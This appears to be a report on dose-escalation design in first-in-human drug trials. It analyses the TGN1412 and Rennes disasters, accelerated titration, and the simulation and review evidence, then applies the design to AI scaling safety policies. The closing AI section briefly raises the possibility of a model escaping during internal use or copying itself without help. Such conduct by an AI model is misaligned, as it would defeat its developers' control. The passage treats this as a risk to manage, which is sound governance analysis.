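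The last increase was 2.5-fold, after a series of doublings. If the harm depended on the total amount taken, another doubling would only have delayed it. At 40 mg a day, volunteers would have passed a total of 250 mg on the seventh day instead of reaching it on the fifth.

The Rennes trial contradicts the assumption that if people tolerate a dose, a moderately higher one is unlikely to cause severe harm. It also shows why investigators need to match the observation period to the way people will take the drug, since the results of a single 100 mg dose gave almost no indication of how people would respond to 50 mg a day for five days.

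Experience with similar drugs was little help in predicting the harm. Other FAAH inhibitors had already reached phase 2, and the American regulator concluded that the harm was unique to BIA 10-2474, as BioCentury's *FDA* (2016) reports. Chemistry World's *Unpicking a clinical trial death* describes later research that found the drug affected proteins other than its intended target. Drugs with the same target can have different structures, and so different effects on other proteins. Dancey and colleagues' criterion refers to a *chemical* class, and investigators who read it as "drugs with the same target" would be falsely reassured.

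The volunteers also had nothing to gain from such a high dose. The committee calculated that 50 mg was 10 to 40 times the dose thought to block FAAH completely, according to Pharmafile's *French clinical trial tragedy astonishing and unprecedented says report*. Complete blocking would therefore take 1.25 to 5 mg, which the single-dose groups had already reached in August. Unlike oncologists testing a cytotoxic drug, the investigators could expect no more effect from a higher dose, only more information about safety.

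As in London, the inquiries did not find that the trial's design had broken the rules. IGAS (2016), the French government's social affairs inspectorate, considered the animal data sufficient to justify giving the drug to people, but criticised the decision to continue giving it after the first man had gone to hospital.

### Treating one person first

After the London trial, the British expert group recommended giving the first dose of a novel, potentially high-risk drug to only one person and waiting long enough for a reaction to develop before dosing anyone else, according to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*. Trial staff often call this person the sentinel. All six men in the London trial had symptoms within two hours, so waiting that long after the first dose would have spared five of them.

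The Royal Statistical Society asked investigators to justify the interval between dosing one person and the next, and the size of the dose steps. It also wanted protocols to state how long safety-related laboratory results would take. In the TGN1412 trial, blood samples taken eight hours after the infusion showed the men had lost about 97% of their lymphocytes (the white blood cells that include T cells). The samples went to an outside laboratory, so the doctors did not have the results while the men were deteriorating. The society went further than Dancey and colleagues on unfamiliar drugs by proposing to treat any first-in-class drug as high-risk and to exclude healthy volunteers from its first trial.

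The European Medicines Agency issued its own advice in 2007 on the order and interval of dosing within a group. Applied Clinical Trials' *Phase I death France update* reports that nine years later, contrary to that advice, the eight men in the 50 mg group in Rennes all started at the same time. Dosing one man first, as a sentinel, would have helped only if the investigators had waited much longer than is usual for a single dose. With a one-day gap, the second man would have been on his fourth dose when the first fell ill. To protect the others, one man would have had to take the drug for at least five days, and preferably the full ten, before anyone else started.

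An accelerated cancer trial already works this way, since it starts with single-patient groups. In both disasters, such groups would probably have limited the harm to one person, though they would not have saved that person. A sentinel protects the others well only when most people react to the drug, as in London.

After Rennes, the French committee called for detailed arguments to justify the highest planned dose relative to the dose expected to work. It also asked for a consensus on "more reasonable and careful practices" in raising doses, as BioCentury's *French group outlines first-in-man trial precautions* (2016) reports. The European Medicines Agency revised its guideline in 2017 and extended it from first-in-human trials to other early trials. The agency asks for a stated limit on dose increases, and for smaller steps when blood levels may rise faster than the dose. Both requests are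 relevant to Rennes, but investigators can follow the second only if they wait for the blood results.

### Why antibodies that activate T cells start so low

Cancer researchers still develop antibodies that activate T cells, and many newer ones bind to a tumour cell at one end and a T cell at the other. These drugs meet only some of the checklist's criteria for large early steps. They can cause fatal cytokine release, and animal tests may not reveal the dose that triggers it. But it usually starts soon after an infusion, so doctors can watch for it and treat it.

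Investigators deal with the first problem by starting very low. Jung and colleagues set the starting dose of the bowel cancer antibody CC-3 at 50 micrograms. To choose it, they measured how strongly different amounts activated human T cells and made them release cytokines, and compared the results with blood levels of CC-1, a sister antibody already in a trial. They also drew on experience with two other kinds of antibody that engage T cells.

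In a conventional trial, each tenfold reduction in the starting dose adds about eight steps of 33% at the end of the modified Fibonacci series, or 24 more patients in cohorts of three. An accelerated trial that doubles the dose at each step and treats one patient per dose adds only three or four patients. This makes it practical to start so low that even a large error in the laboratory estimate should not be dangerous. If the estimate is badly wrong, only one person is exposed at first.

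This caution still disadvantages patients on the lowest doses. In the accelerated phase of the CC-3 trial, each patient receives the same dose every week by infusion for up to 16 weeks, so the first patient could spend almost four months on one eightieth of the highest planned dose. Intrapatient escalation would avoid this, but earlier doses might help patients tolerate later ones, as may have happened in the AFM11 trial, and so hide the risk to patients who start at those later doses.

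The closest thing to a test of the low-start approach is TGN1412's return to trials in healthy volunteers, at very low doses and under the new name TAB08. *In or out of control* reports that it produced a signal typical of regulatory T cells, which restrain the immune system, and that the results led to trials in patients with rheumatoid arthritis. That review describes TAB08 as a modified version of TGN1412, whereas *Self-Recognition* treats the two as the same antibody. If they are the same, the London disaster was due more to the dose than to the antibody itself.

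### ART001: a treatment that nobody can withdraw

Doctors can reduce or stop most drugs, but a gene-editing treatment permanently changes the patient's cells. *Clinical safety and tolerability of in vivo gene editing drug ART001* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in ten patients with an inherited disease in which a faulty protein, transthyretin (TTR), builds up in nerves and the heart. ART001 consists of tiny fat particles that carry gene-editing instructions to the liver, where they disable the TTR gene. Each patient received one infusion.

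| Dose (mg/kg) | Increase | Patients | Average fall in TTR after 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | – | 1 | No clear relation to dose |
| 0.15 | 200% | 1 | No clear relation to dose |
| 0.3 | 100% | 1 | No clear relation to dose |
| 0.5 | 67% | 1 | 78% |
| 0.7 | 40% | 3 | 86% |
| 1.0 | 43% | 3 | 92% |

Under the trial's unusual switch rule, the investigators went to the next dose after a single patient if that patient had no DLT and TTR had not fallen to the target level. Otherwise, they expanded the group to three. Jiang and colleagues don't give the target, but the results would fit a figure of about 80%. A rule like this slows the trial when the drug starts to work, even if nobody has had a side effect. In Rennes, a similar rule based on FAAH would have taken effect at or below 5 mg.

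A harmful edit would be permanent, which is a reason to take small steps. But each patient gets a single infusion, so a patient's dose can't be raised later, and anyone treated at an ineffective dose loses the chance to benefit from the trial. Four patients received less than 0.7 mg/kg, compared with at least twelve under a 3+3 rule.

The safety margin was smaller than the low starting dose suggests. The highest dose that caused no harm in monkeys was 1 mg/kg. The investigators divided it by three for body surface area, which gave a human equivalent of about 0.33 mg/kg, then by six for safety, which gave 0.056, and rounded down to 0.05. The single patient at 0.5 mg/kg had already exceeded the human equivalent, and the last three patients received three times as much.

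None of the ten patients had a serious adverse event during at least 72 weeks of follow-up. One patient at 1.0 mg/kg had a brief, mild rise in a liver enzyme. Another had a severe but short-lived rise in blood fats, which Jiang and colleagues list as drug-related although the patient's blood fats were already abnormal. The long follow-up is reassuring for these ten people, but it came too late to guide the escalation, because the investigators treated all ten between 8 August and 30 November 2023, an average of at most about 23 days per step.

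This type of drug may cause late reactions. In a trial of the similar treatment NTLA-2001, 6 of 14 patients on 1.0 mg/kg or its equivalent had delayed rises in liver enzymes, and in another trial one patient died after such a rise. If ART001 carried the same 43% risk at that dose, there would be a 19% chance that none of three patients had a delayed rise, so the ART001 results can't establish that it is safer for the liver than NTLA-2001. The investigators also registered the ART001 trial only after treating everyone, which makes it harder for outsiders to check that they had fixed the escalation rule beforehand.

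### APC148: a smaller step after a high blood level

APC148 blocks enzymes that some bacteria use to destroy antibiotics. In *Phase I dose-ascending, safety, and pharmacokinetics study of APC148*, Bolstad, Hovland and colleagues (2026) tested single infusions in 46 healthy adults in Sweden, 34 of whom received the drug and 12 a placebo. The doses were 50, 150, 300, 450, 650 and 760 mg, so the increases shrank from 200% to 100%, 50%, 44% and 17%.

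The trial had some features of an accelerated design. Four people received the drug at the lowest dose, where the investigators expected no relevant effect, and six received it at each of the other doses. In every group, two participants went first, one receiving APC148 and the other a placebo. This let the investigators test each dose in one person before the rest of the group, without revealing who had received the drug. A safety committee reviewed side effects and blood levels before each increase.

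The last step was small because one participant on 650 mg came close to the maximum exposure the investigators had estimated, although nobody in the trial had more than a mild side effect. Exposure had risen almost exactly in proportion to the dose, so the investigators could predict it at higher doses. Another 44% step would have taken anyone already above 69% of the maximum past it, while a 17% step would do so only for someone above 86%.

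This warning to slow down appeared in only one of the six people who received 650 mg, so the investigators would have had a five in six chance of missing it if they had treated only one person at that dose. APC148 otherwise looks like a good candidate for large steps, since its side effects were mild, its blood levels were predictable and its half-life was under about three hours.

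## How safe and how fast these trials have been

When Simon and colleagues proposed accelerated titration, they had no completed trials of it, so they tested it by simulation. They generated 1,000 simulated trials from each of the 20 sets of values estimated from real trials, and ran all four designs on them. Every simulated patient stayed for three courses. All the designs except design 1 included intrapatient escalation. The table gives the average numbers per trial, with patients grouped by their worst toxicity in the three courses.

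| Design | Patients | Grade 0–1 at worst | Grade 3 at worst | Grade 4 at worst | Share of patients with grade 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (conventional) | 39.9 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.9 | 5% |
| 2 | 24.4 | 7.9 | 6.2 | 3.0 | 12% |
| 3 | 20.7 | 3.9 | 6.8 | 4.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 21.2 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.2 | 15% |

Design 4 needed 18.7 fewer patients than design 1, and nearly all of that reduction (18.5) was in patients with at most mild toxicity. All four designs were about equally good at finding the true MTD.

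The reduction in trial size depended heavily on the drug. For six of the 20 sets of values, the conventional design needed more than 55 patients on average, because the starting dose was so far below the MTD. The accelerated trials varied much less in size, since each additional harmless dose level added only one patient.

In this simulation "grade 4" also covers grade 5, so the figures can't show how often each design would lead to a death.

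### Number of patients harmed and risk per patient

Grade 4 toxicity affects 1.3 more patients per trial under design 4 than under the conventional design (design 1), and the share of patients affected triples from 5% to 15%. Part of the increase in the share arises because the accelerated trial is only about half as large. If design 4 had caused exactly as many cases as design 1, the share would still have risen to 9%, because fewer patients took harmless doses. The rest of the increase, from 9% to 15%, is additional harm.

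The number of people harmed per trial is more useful than the percentage to a regulator comparing ways to test a drug. A low percentage could mislead, because investigators can always lower it by treating more patients at doses too small to have any effect. The percentage matters more to a patient deciding whether to join. Under design 4, her risk of grade 4 toxicity is about 15% instead of 5%, but her chance of having at most mild toxicity, and so probably too low a dose, falls from 58% to 23%.

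Designs 2 and 4 each spare about 14 patients a probably inadequate dose for every additional patient with grade 4 toxicity. Design 3 spares only eight, and Simon and colleagues concluded that it had no real advantage over design 4.

Results also varied widely between drugs, which these averages don't show. The three trials with the smallest gaps between warning and harm account for roughly a third or more of the additional grade 4 toxicity under design 4. The conventional design wasn't safe for every drug either. With six of the 20 sets of values, three or more patients per trial had grade 4 toxicity under that design. Three of the six came from the trials with substantial cumulative toxicity. In the other three, toxicity rose steeply with dose and the same patient reacted quite differently from one course to the next.

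### How much of the harm comes from intrapatient escalation

Simon and colleagues also ran the accelerated designs with each patient's dose held constant unless toxicity required a reduction. This hardly changed the number of patients needed.

| Design, without intrapatient escalation | Grade 0–1 at worst | Grade 3 at worst | Grade 4 at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 10.3 | 5.2 | 2.2 |
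| 3 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 2.8 |

In this form, design 4 results in an average of 8.2 patients per trial with grade 3 or 4 toxicity, less than one more than the conventional design. It still has 16 fewer patients with at most mild toxicity. Most of the benefit therefore comes from treating one patient per dose and doubling the dose. Adding intrapatient escalation to the conventional design lowers the number of patients with at most mild toxicity only from 23.3 to 19.3.

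There is little evidence on whether intrapatient escalation does lasting harm. Dancey and colleagues note that the 20 original trials showed no ill effect from it, and they quote the view, from a 1996 workshop report, that cumulative toxicity is too rare to justify banning it. But only 9.5% of the patients in those trials had their own dose raised, too few to rule out an uncommon late effect.

### Fewer patients does not always mean a shorter trial

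Simon and colleagues measured speed by counting cohorts. Design 2 uses the same 40% dose steps as the conventional design but needs slightly more cohorts, because it sometimes overshoots and then has to test lower doses. Designs 3 and 4 need substantially fewer.

The number of cohorts gives a fair estimate of a trial's length only if patients are waiting to join, because investigators can then enrol three people almost as quickly as one. If suitable patients are scarce, the trial's length depends mostly on how many it needs, so design 2 also saves time.

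### Comparisons with other designs

Simon and colleagues compared their designs only with the conventional one. Rogatko and colleagues compared accelerated titration with EWOC, the model-based method some of them had developed.

The simulations used a dose scale from 0 to 1 and placed the true MTD, where a third of patients have a DLT, at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.7. At the bottom of the scale, 20%, 50% or 80% of patients had moderate or worse toxicity. This gave nine scenarios, each with 1,000 simulated trials per design. The accelerated trials started at 0.01 or 0.1 and slowed down at the first moderate toxicity. They used three sets of dose steps, one of which followed the FDA's conditions for the OVI-117 trial. Every EWOC trial had 30 patients.

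In most scenarios, 10–25% of patients in accelerated trials had a DLT, but the share was close to 50% when the starting dose was already the MTD. Under EWOC, the share was usually slightly below its 33% target. The accelerated trials therefore typically caused fewer DLTs than EWOC, with an average of 22.8% of patients affected. The paper's title claim that EWOC is "safer" depends on the scenarios where accelerated titration starts at the MTD.

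Those scenarios make accelerated titration look worse than it would be in practice. Rogatko and colleagues programmed the first patient in every trial to have no more than mild toxicity, so the second patient always received 1.69 to 2 times the MTD. In reality, at least a third of first patients at the MTD would have moderate or worse toxicity, which would end the accelerated phase. The EWOC trials also assumed the first patient would be safe, but they started at zero on the dose scale, well below the MTD. The result is still a useful warning about starting doses. If animal data are badly misleading and the first patient happens to tolerate the drug, an accelerated trial gives the next patient a dose far into the toxic range.

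The evidence on accuracy is stronger. When the MTD was 0.5 or 0.7, accelerated trials estimated it less accurately than EWOC did. EWOC also gave a larger share of patients a dose within 15% of the MTD in every scenario. It still had an advantage when the simulated drugs' dose–toxicity curves differed from those its model assumed.

Some of this difference comes from how Rogatko and colleagues set up the test. EWOC can choose any dose on the scale, while an accelerated trial must use fixed levels. If those levels are 50% apart, about a quarter of possible MTDs have no level within 15% of them, so even a perfectly run trial would miss the target in those cases. EWOC also benefits from the frequent moderate toxicity at low doses. If the second patient has moderate toxicity at 0.02, the accelerated trial needs eight steps of 50% to reach an MTD of 0.5. Patients in this model have some risk of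 a DLT even at the lowest dose, so a trial with many steps has many chances to stop too early.

*Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics of various Phase I oncology designs* (Ananthakrishnan, Green and colleagues, 2016) reports simulations of eleven designs, including a simplified version of accelerated titration. This version tests each dose in one patient until the first DLT, ignores moderate toxicity and then follows the 3+3 rule. Doses rise in modified Fibonacci steps, so only the smaller cohorts speed up the trial. The simulated trials started two levels below the true MTD, the dose at which 20% of patients had a DLT. The researchers ran 10,000 trials for each of three dose–toxicity curves, which differed in how toxic the level above the MTD was.

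| DLT rate one level above the MTD | Median patients: 3+3 / accelerated | Patients treated above the MTD: 3+3 / accelerated | Trials that choose too high an MTD: 3+3 / accelerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71% | 12 / 6 | 18% / 43% | 2% / 22% |
| 42% | 15 / 7 | 23% / 47% | 19% / 48% |
| 34% | 15 / 8 | 24% / 49% | 28% / 56% |

Here too the percentages exaggerate the difference in the number of people affected. With the first curve, about three patients per accelerated trial received a dose above the MTD, compared with about two and a half per 3+3 trial.

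The errors in choosing the MTD are more serious, because the next trial will give the chosen dose to many more people. With the first curve, a patient has a 29% chance of tolerating a dose that causes a DLT in 71% of patients. If she does, the next patient receives the next higher dose, at which almost everyone has a DLT. The trial then stops and selects the level below as the MTD, though only one person has tried it. The chance of getting through all four levels without a DLT is 0.99 × 0.96 × 0.80 × 0.29, or 22%, which accounts for the whole error rate in the table.

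Simon's designs guard against this mistake by requiring six patients at the recommended dose and slowing dose escalation after moderate toxicity. The results of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues are therefore a poor guide to how designs 3 and 4 perform, but they show what could happen if investigators kept the single-patient cohorts and dropped these safeguards.

### What happened in the first 36 trials

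Dancey and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on safety in real patients. They reviewed 36 trials, which enrolled 911 people. The median trial had 22 patients, close to the 21 that Simon and colleagues had predicted for designs 3 and 4. Typically, five patients took part in a trial's accelerated phase.

In four of the 36 trials, the accelerated phase took patients above the dose the investigators later recommended for phase 2, but never by more than one dose level. Thirteen patients died from obvious or suspected toxicity, only one of them at a dose prescribed during the accelerated phase. Dancey and colleagues concluded that safety was acceptable.

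These results are reassuring, but the samples are small. Four trials in 36 is 11%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 26%. If the average trial also had five patients in the accelerated phase, about 180 people went through it. One death among 180 is compatible with a true risk as high as 3%.

Dancey and colleagues also raise a problem with their own way of counting. They attribute an overdose or a death to acceleration only if the dose was part of the accelerated phase, but a fast start can also lead to overdoses after that phase ends. An accelerated trial is more likely to move past a dose that is too high for many patients, because the one patient who receives it may happen to tolerate it. If the next patient's reaction then ends the accelerated phase, the investigators add two more patients at a dose even further above the MTD. A conventional trial would have treated three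 patients at each lower dose, and their reactions might have stopped the escalation sooner.

The figures are consistent with such an effect. In the median trial, six patients received more than the recommended dose, none of them in the accelerated phase. Even in a 3+3 trial, it is normal for some patients to exceed that dose. Measuring how much acceleration added would require testing the same drug with and without it. Simon's simulation made this comparison with artificial patients, and about two more patients per trial had grade 3 or 4 toxicity under design 4 than under the conventional design.

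Boris Freidlin and Larry Rubinstein, two of the three reviewers, had helped invent the designs. The reviewers decided which trials to include and which deaths to attribute to the accelerated phase, so an independent review would carry more weight. However, they stated their definitions and reported the later overshoot, a caveat that weakens their own case. The choice of trials may matter more than the reviewers' interests, because the review covered only published trials that cited the 1997 paper, and the investigators in those trials had mostly picked drugs that seemed suitable for large steps.

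### Accelerated and conventional trials side by side

Other researchers who compared accelerated trials with conventional ones found much less benefit than the simulations had predicted. *"Classical 3 + 3 design" versus "accelerated titration designs"* (Penel, Isambert and colleagues, 2009) analysed 270 cancer trials published between 1997 and 2008, about 10% of which used accelerated titration. In the accelerated trials, 46% of patients received less than the recommended phase 2 dose, compared with 56% in the 3+3 trials. The accelerated trials covered seven dose levels instead of five, but they did not enrol fewer patients, finish recruiting sooner or help more patients.

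*Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials* (Le Tourneau, Gan and colleagues, 2012) covered 84 first-in-human trials of molecularly targeted drugs, all of which had reached an MTD. Some used 3+3 or accelerated titration, and a few used a modified continual reassessment method (CRM), in which a statistical model updates its estimate of the MTD as results come in.

| | 3+3 | Accelerated titration | Modified CRM |
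|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 41 | 35 | 6 |
| Patients per trial, mean | 44 | 41 | 38 |
| Patients below the MTD, mean | 20 | 19 | 23 |
| Patients above the MTD, mean | 9 | 10 | 4 |
| Dose levels, median | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| MTD as a multiple of the starting dose, mean | 9 | 22 | 30 |

This agrees fairly well with Dancey's review on safety, because accelerated trials exposed only about one more patient to doses above the MTD. The CRM trials exposed fewer than half as many patients to such doses. That fits the simulations that favour model-based designs, but six trials are too few to rely on.

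Both groups of rule-based trials treated more patients above the MTD than the 3+3 rule requires, which is at most six at the dose that ends the escalation. According to Le Tourneau and colleagues, the published reports did not explain why investigators had gone beyond the rules. In a few trials, investigators later lowered the MTD because toxicity appeared after the observation period, so patients treated at a dose that had seemed tolerable were then counted as treated above the MTD.

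*Risks and benefits associated with novel phase 1 oncology trial designs* (Koyfman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2007) reviewed 149 trials of cytotoxic drugs, with 4,532 patients. Trials with intrapatient escalation, or with fewer than three patients at some doses, had about the same rates of toxicity and tumour response as other trials. They also did not give the recommended dose to more of their patients. These findings do not cover large dose steps, which Koyfman and colleagues analysed separately.

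### Why the predicted saving failed to appear

Simon and colleagues simulated every design on the same drugs, but in real trials investigators choose a design to suit the drug. Le Tourneau and colleagues suggest that investigators choose a faster design when animal studies show a wide margin between effective and toxic doses, and that the same margin leads to a starting dose far below the MTD. Dancey and colleagues similarly found that investigators often set a much lower starting dose when they planned to accelerate. The accelerated trials then had to raise the dose further to reach the MTD, which offset much of the benefit of accelerating.

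A rough calculation shows the size of this effect. With modified Fibonacci steps and no DLTs on the way, a 3+3 trial treats 15 patients below an MTD that is 9 times the starting dose, and 24 below one that is 22 times the starting dose. The accelerated trials had an average of 19 patients below the MTD while covering the wider range, so they probably did save some patients. However, an accelerated trial that doubled the dose all the way would need only five. (The averages conceal a wide spread, with MTDs from 1 to 216 times the starting dose among the accelerated trials, so the true saving could be quite different.)

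Part of the difference between 5 and 19 must come from trials that left the accelerated phase early or took smaller steps than Simon's. The two NCI trials that O'Sullivan Coyne and colleagues reported in 2025 show how much trials can differ in these ways, even when they test related drugs. The table shows where patients enrolled, including one in the LMP744 column who never started treatment.

| | LMP776 (design 4) | LMP744 (design 3) |
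|---|---|---|
| Below the MTD | 20 (59%) | 7 (19%) |
| At the MTD | 7 (21%) | 18 (50%) |
| Above the MTD | 7 (21%) | 11 (31%) |

The LMP776 trial used 20 patients to pass the six dose levels below the MTD. A 3+3 trial would have needed 18 if nobody had a DLT, so acceleration saved no patients. The LMP744 trial used seven patients to pass the five levels below the MTD, and a 3+3 trial would have needed at least 15. The comparison does not show that design 3 is better than design 4, because the drugs and their starting doses differed.

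Even so, the LMP744 trial treated 35 patients, one more than the LMP776 trial. The LMP744 investigators enrolled extra patients at the MTD to take tumour biopsies and measure what the drug did inside the cells. Many phase 1 trials now add patients at the recommended dose in this way, and faster escalation does not change how many are added. Comparing total trial sizes therefore understates what acceleration saves.

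Le Tourneau and colleagues found durations for only 20 of their 84 trials, with a median of 27.5 months. The median was 28 months for the 10 accelerated trials and 26 months for the 8 conventional ones, but the team considered this too little information for a comparison. Escalating over a ninety-fold range takes about 15 months under the 3+3 design if patients enter a week apart, so most of these trials must have spent a long time recruiting, adding patients at the recommended dose or following them up.

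The LMP744 trial recruited patients from February 2017 to June 2022, at an average of about one every eight weeks. This is far slower than the one per week used in the earlier calculations. At that pace, needing eight fewer patients at low doses would save more than a year. But the average includes the biopsy stage and part of the Covid pandemic, so recruitment may have been faster during escalation.

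The comparison by Le Tourneau and colleagues also leaves out trials that never reached an MTD, and acceleration may help most in these trials. Such trials have become common. *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*, a review of trials from 2020 to 2022, found that 48% of dose-escalation trials did not reach an MTD.

That review also found that the share of trials using the 3+3 design had fallen to 74%, from 88% in an earlier review. Designs that use a statistical model or preset limits, such as CRM and BOIN, gained the most. Accelerated titration was not among the three most common methods, although reviewers may record some accelerated trials as 3+3 because they end with that design. The rate of DLTs differed significantly between methods, but if investigators match the design to the drug, the difference could reflect the drugs as easily as the designs.

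### Deaths compared with other phase 1 trials

Dancey and colleagues argue that phase 1 trials may be too cautious, citing a 2005 review by Horstmann and colleagues in which only 0.5% of patients died from toxicity. Rogatko and colleagues report that the review covered all 460 adult phase 1 cancer trials that one NCI programme sponsored between 1991 and 2002, with 11,935 participants. About one participant in ten had a tumour response.

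In Dancey's 36 accelerated trials, 13 of 911 patients (1.4%, 95% confidence interval 0.8% to 2.4%) died from toxicity, nearly three times Horstmann's rate of 0.5%. At Horstmann's rate, the expected number of deaths would be four or five, and the probability of 13 or more would be about one in a thousand, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

Treating fewer patients at harmless doses would raise the death rate per patient in accelerated trials without adding any deaths, but this probably explains little of the difference. The trials averaged 25 patients in one review and 26 in the other. Penel's figures suggest that accelerated trials treat 54% of their patients at or above the recommended dose, compared with 44% in other trials. If deaths occur only at those doses, the expected number of deaths rises only from 4.6 to 5.6.

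Differences between the trials could easily explain more. Horstmann and colleagues did not limit their review to first trials of new drugs. Dancey and colleagues left out trials of drug combinations and concentrated on new agents, whose side effects doctors know less about. Dancey and colleagues also counted deaths in which toxicity was only suspected. It is hard to judge whether toxicity caused a death in a patient with advanced cancer, and a stricter definition could remove several of the 13 deaths. The two groups of trials also had different sponsors, and Dancey and colleagues relied on published reports, whereas Horstmann and colleagues covered one sponsor's entire programme.

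The timing of the deaths is also evidence against blaming the accelerated phase. One of the roughly 180 patients in that phase died, a rate of about 0.6%, which is close to Horstmann's figure. The other 12 deaths were among roughly 730 patients in the later parts of the trials, a rate of 1.6%. These patients took higher doses, so a higher rate is expected, but any deaths from later overshoot would also appear in this group.

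More recent deaths fit the same pattern. In the LMP744 trial, a patient receiving 260 milligrams per square metre a day, the dose level above the MTD, was hospitalised with severe nausea, vomiting and dehydration and died of a blood clot in the lungs. The investigators considered the death possibly related to treatment. It came after a 37% dose increase rather than a doubling. Both deaths in the rogocekib trial also came after the accelerated phase.

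## How AI scaling could copy the design

AI developers face a problem like that of investigators in a first-in-human trial. Developers make each new model more capable mainly by using more computing power to train it, and they don't know in advance at what point a model could do serious harm. Large increases in computing power save time while that point is far away, but a single one could take the developer past it.

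Nobody appears to have proposed accelerated titration as a way to manage AI scaling, so the comparison below is this report's own and is untested. A few writers have come close. In *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, a physician who has worked on clinical trials compares the two industries and discusses stricter assessments of AI models, inspired by clinical trials. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) contains a plan for a partnership of allied governments and companies that would build each new supercomputer, and train each new model, only if the previous stage had succeeded. The partners would decide whether to continue roughly every one to two years. The precedent is CERN, the European physics laboratory, which built larger and larger particle accelerators one at a time. The stated reasons for going step by step are to spread out the investment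 and let the partners build trust.

### What takes the place of the dose

In most drug trials, investigators raise one number. An AI developer can raise several things at once.

| What the developer raises | Unit | Weakness as a "dose" |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Calculations, or effective compute | Capability can rise without it |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Calculations | A small amount can add a lot of capability |
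| Length of unsupervised work | Hours between human checks | The risk depends on the task as well as the time |
| Tool access, such as a web connection | None | Each new tool is a step of unknown size |
| Number of users | People | It changes how often harm could occur, not how capable the model is |

Training compute is the easiest quantity to treat as a dose because a developer can count it and plan it in advance. Most early safety policies used effective compute, which also accounts for better methods. If a new technique halves the calculations needed to train an equally good model, a developer who uses as many calculations as before has doubled the effective compute. Google estimated that a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large.

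Training compute has become a less reliable measure. According to the *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report*, policymakers could use computing power as a stand-in for performance because AI systems gained new abilities fairly predictably as training grew. But developers can now also improve results by letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, analyses this as a way around limits on training compute. The equivalent in a drug trial would be a tablet whose strength depended on how the patient took it.

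A developer who copied the design would therefore need a limit on each of these increases, and should preferably change one at a time, as the investigators in the ixazomib trial did with their two drugs. If a developer doubles training compute, the length of unsupervised work and the number of users all at once, and the effects multiply, the result is an eightfold step. If something then went wrong, it would be hard to tell which increase was responsible.

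### What counts as one cautious exposure

The nearest AI equivalent of giving a new dose to a single patient is using a new model in one closed setting before anyone else gets access. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) recommends releasing a model to trusted parties in stages, such as through private trials, and being willing not to release it at all. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers often use their most advanced systems internally first.

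OpenAI now works in a similar way. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages: research in sealed-off test environments, use by employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage. The stages increase a model's access to the world but do not limit how much more capable it is than the last model.

Treating one patient reveals very little about a dose, but a developer can run the same model thousands of times. If 1,000 independent test runs produce no failure, the true failure rate is probably no higher than about 0.4%. This is an advantage over drug trials only if the test runs resemble later use. They may not, because users try things that testers did not think of.

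Closed settings also protect less than they seem to. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, distinguishes the risks of using a model from the risks of merely possessing it. Someone could steal the model, or it could escape during internal use. A drug harms nobody until someone takes it, but an AI developer starts to take on risk during training, before the model has any users.

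### Moderate warnings and limits

OpenAI's first safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), had something close to toxicity grades. It rated models as low, medium, high or critical in each of four kinds of risk. The next table roughly matches its levels for cyberattacks to the grades that oncologists use.

| Toxicity grade | OpenAI's level | Example for cyberattacks | Consequence |
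|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Low | Helps only with side tasks such as translation | None |
| 2 | Medium | Halves the time skilled attackers need for key tasks | None; OpenAI may release the model |
| 3 | High | Finds ways into well-defended targets without human help | No release until safeguards bring the risk down to medium |
| 4–5 | Critical | Does so for all kinds of software, using flaws nobody knew about | No further development until safeguards bring the risk down to high |

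OpenAI's levels describe what a model could do, whereas a toxicity grade describes harm a patient has already suffered. A developer can therefore, in principle, identify a "critical" model before anyone is hurt. In this respect the levels are more like the blood measurements Collins wanted to use to guide dose increases.

A medium rating did not change the pace of development, so it had no switch rule attached. In 2025 OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* concedes that these levels had little practical use, since every decent model would by then be rated at least medium, but argues that they helped people think about how far a model was from danger. With only high and critical left, the formal scale resembles Storer's design, in which investigators slowed down only after a dose-limiting toxicity.

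Anthropic has come closer to a moderate warning. In 2024 it turned one of its danger thresholds, for models that can copy themselves and operate without help, into a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and prepare stricter safeguards faster, but would no longer apply them automatically. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company considers adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds for models that automate research, with milder versions of the same safeguards.

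The equivalent of the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) is the most capable model that a developer can keep under control with its current safeguards. A drug's MTD stays roughly fixed during a trial, but better safeguards can raise a developer's limit, so scaling need not end at the first limit it reaches.

A developer or regulator could also fix a level in advance, like the dose limit in the CC-3 trial. MIRI's proposal would require approval and oversight for training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> calculations and ban runs above 10<sup>24</sup>. The first level works like a preset switch and the second like a maximum dose. A model could become dangerous without crossing either level, a weakness that MIRI examines.

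### Rules that tie testing to growth

By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies for their most advanced models, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests such models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each initially set a figure for how much effective compute could grow between tests.

| Policy | Test after growth of | Other occasions for testing | Planned gap between warning and danger |
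|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4x | Every 3 months | 6x |
| OpenAI, 2023 | More than 2x | A major algorithmic breakthrough | No number |
| Google, 2024 | 6x | Every 3 months of fine-tuning | At least 6x |

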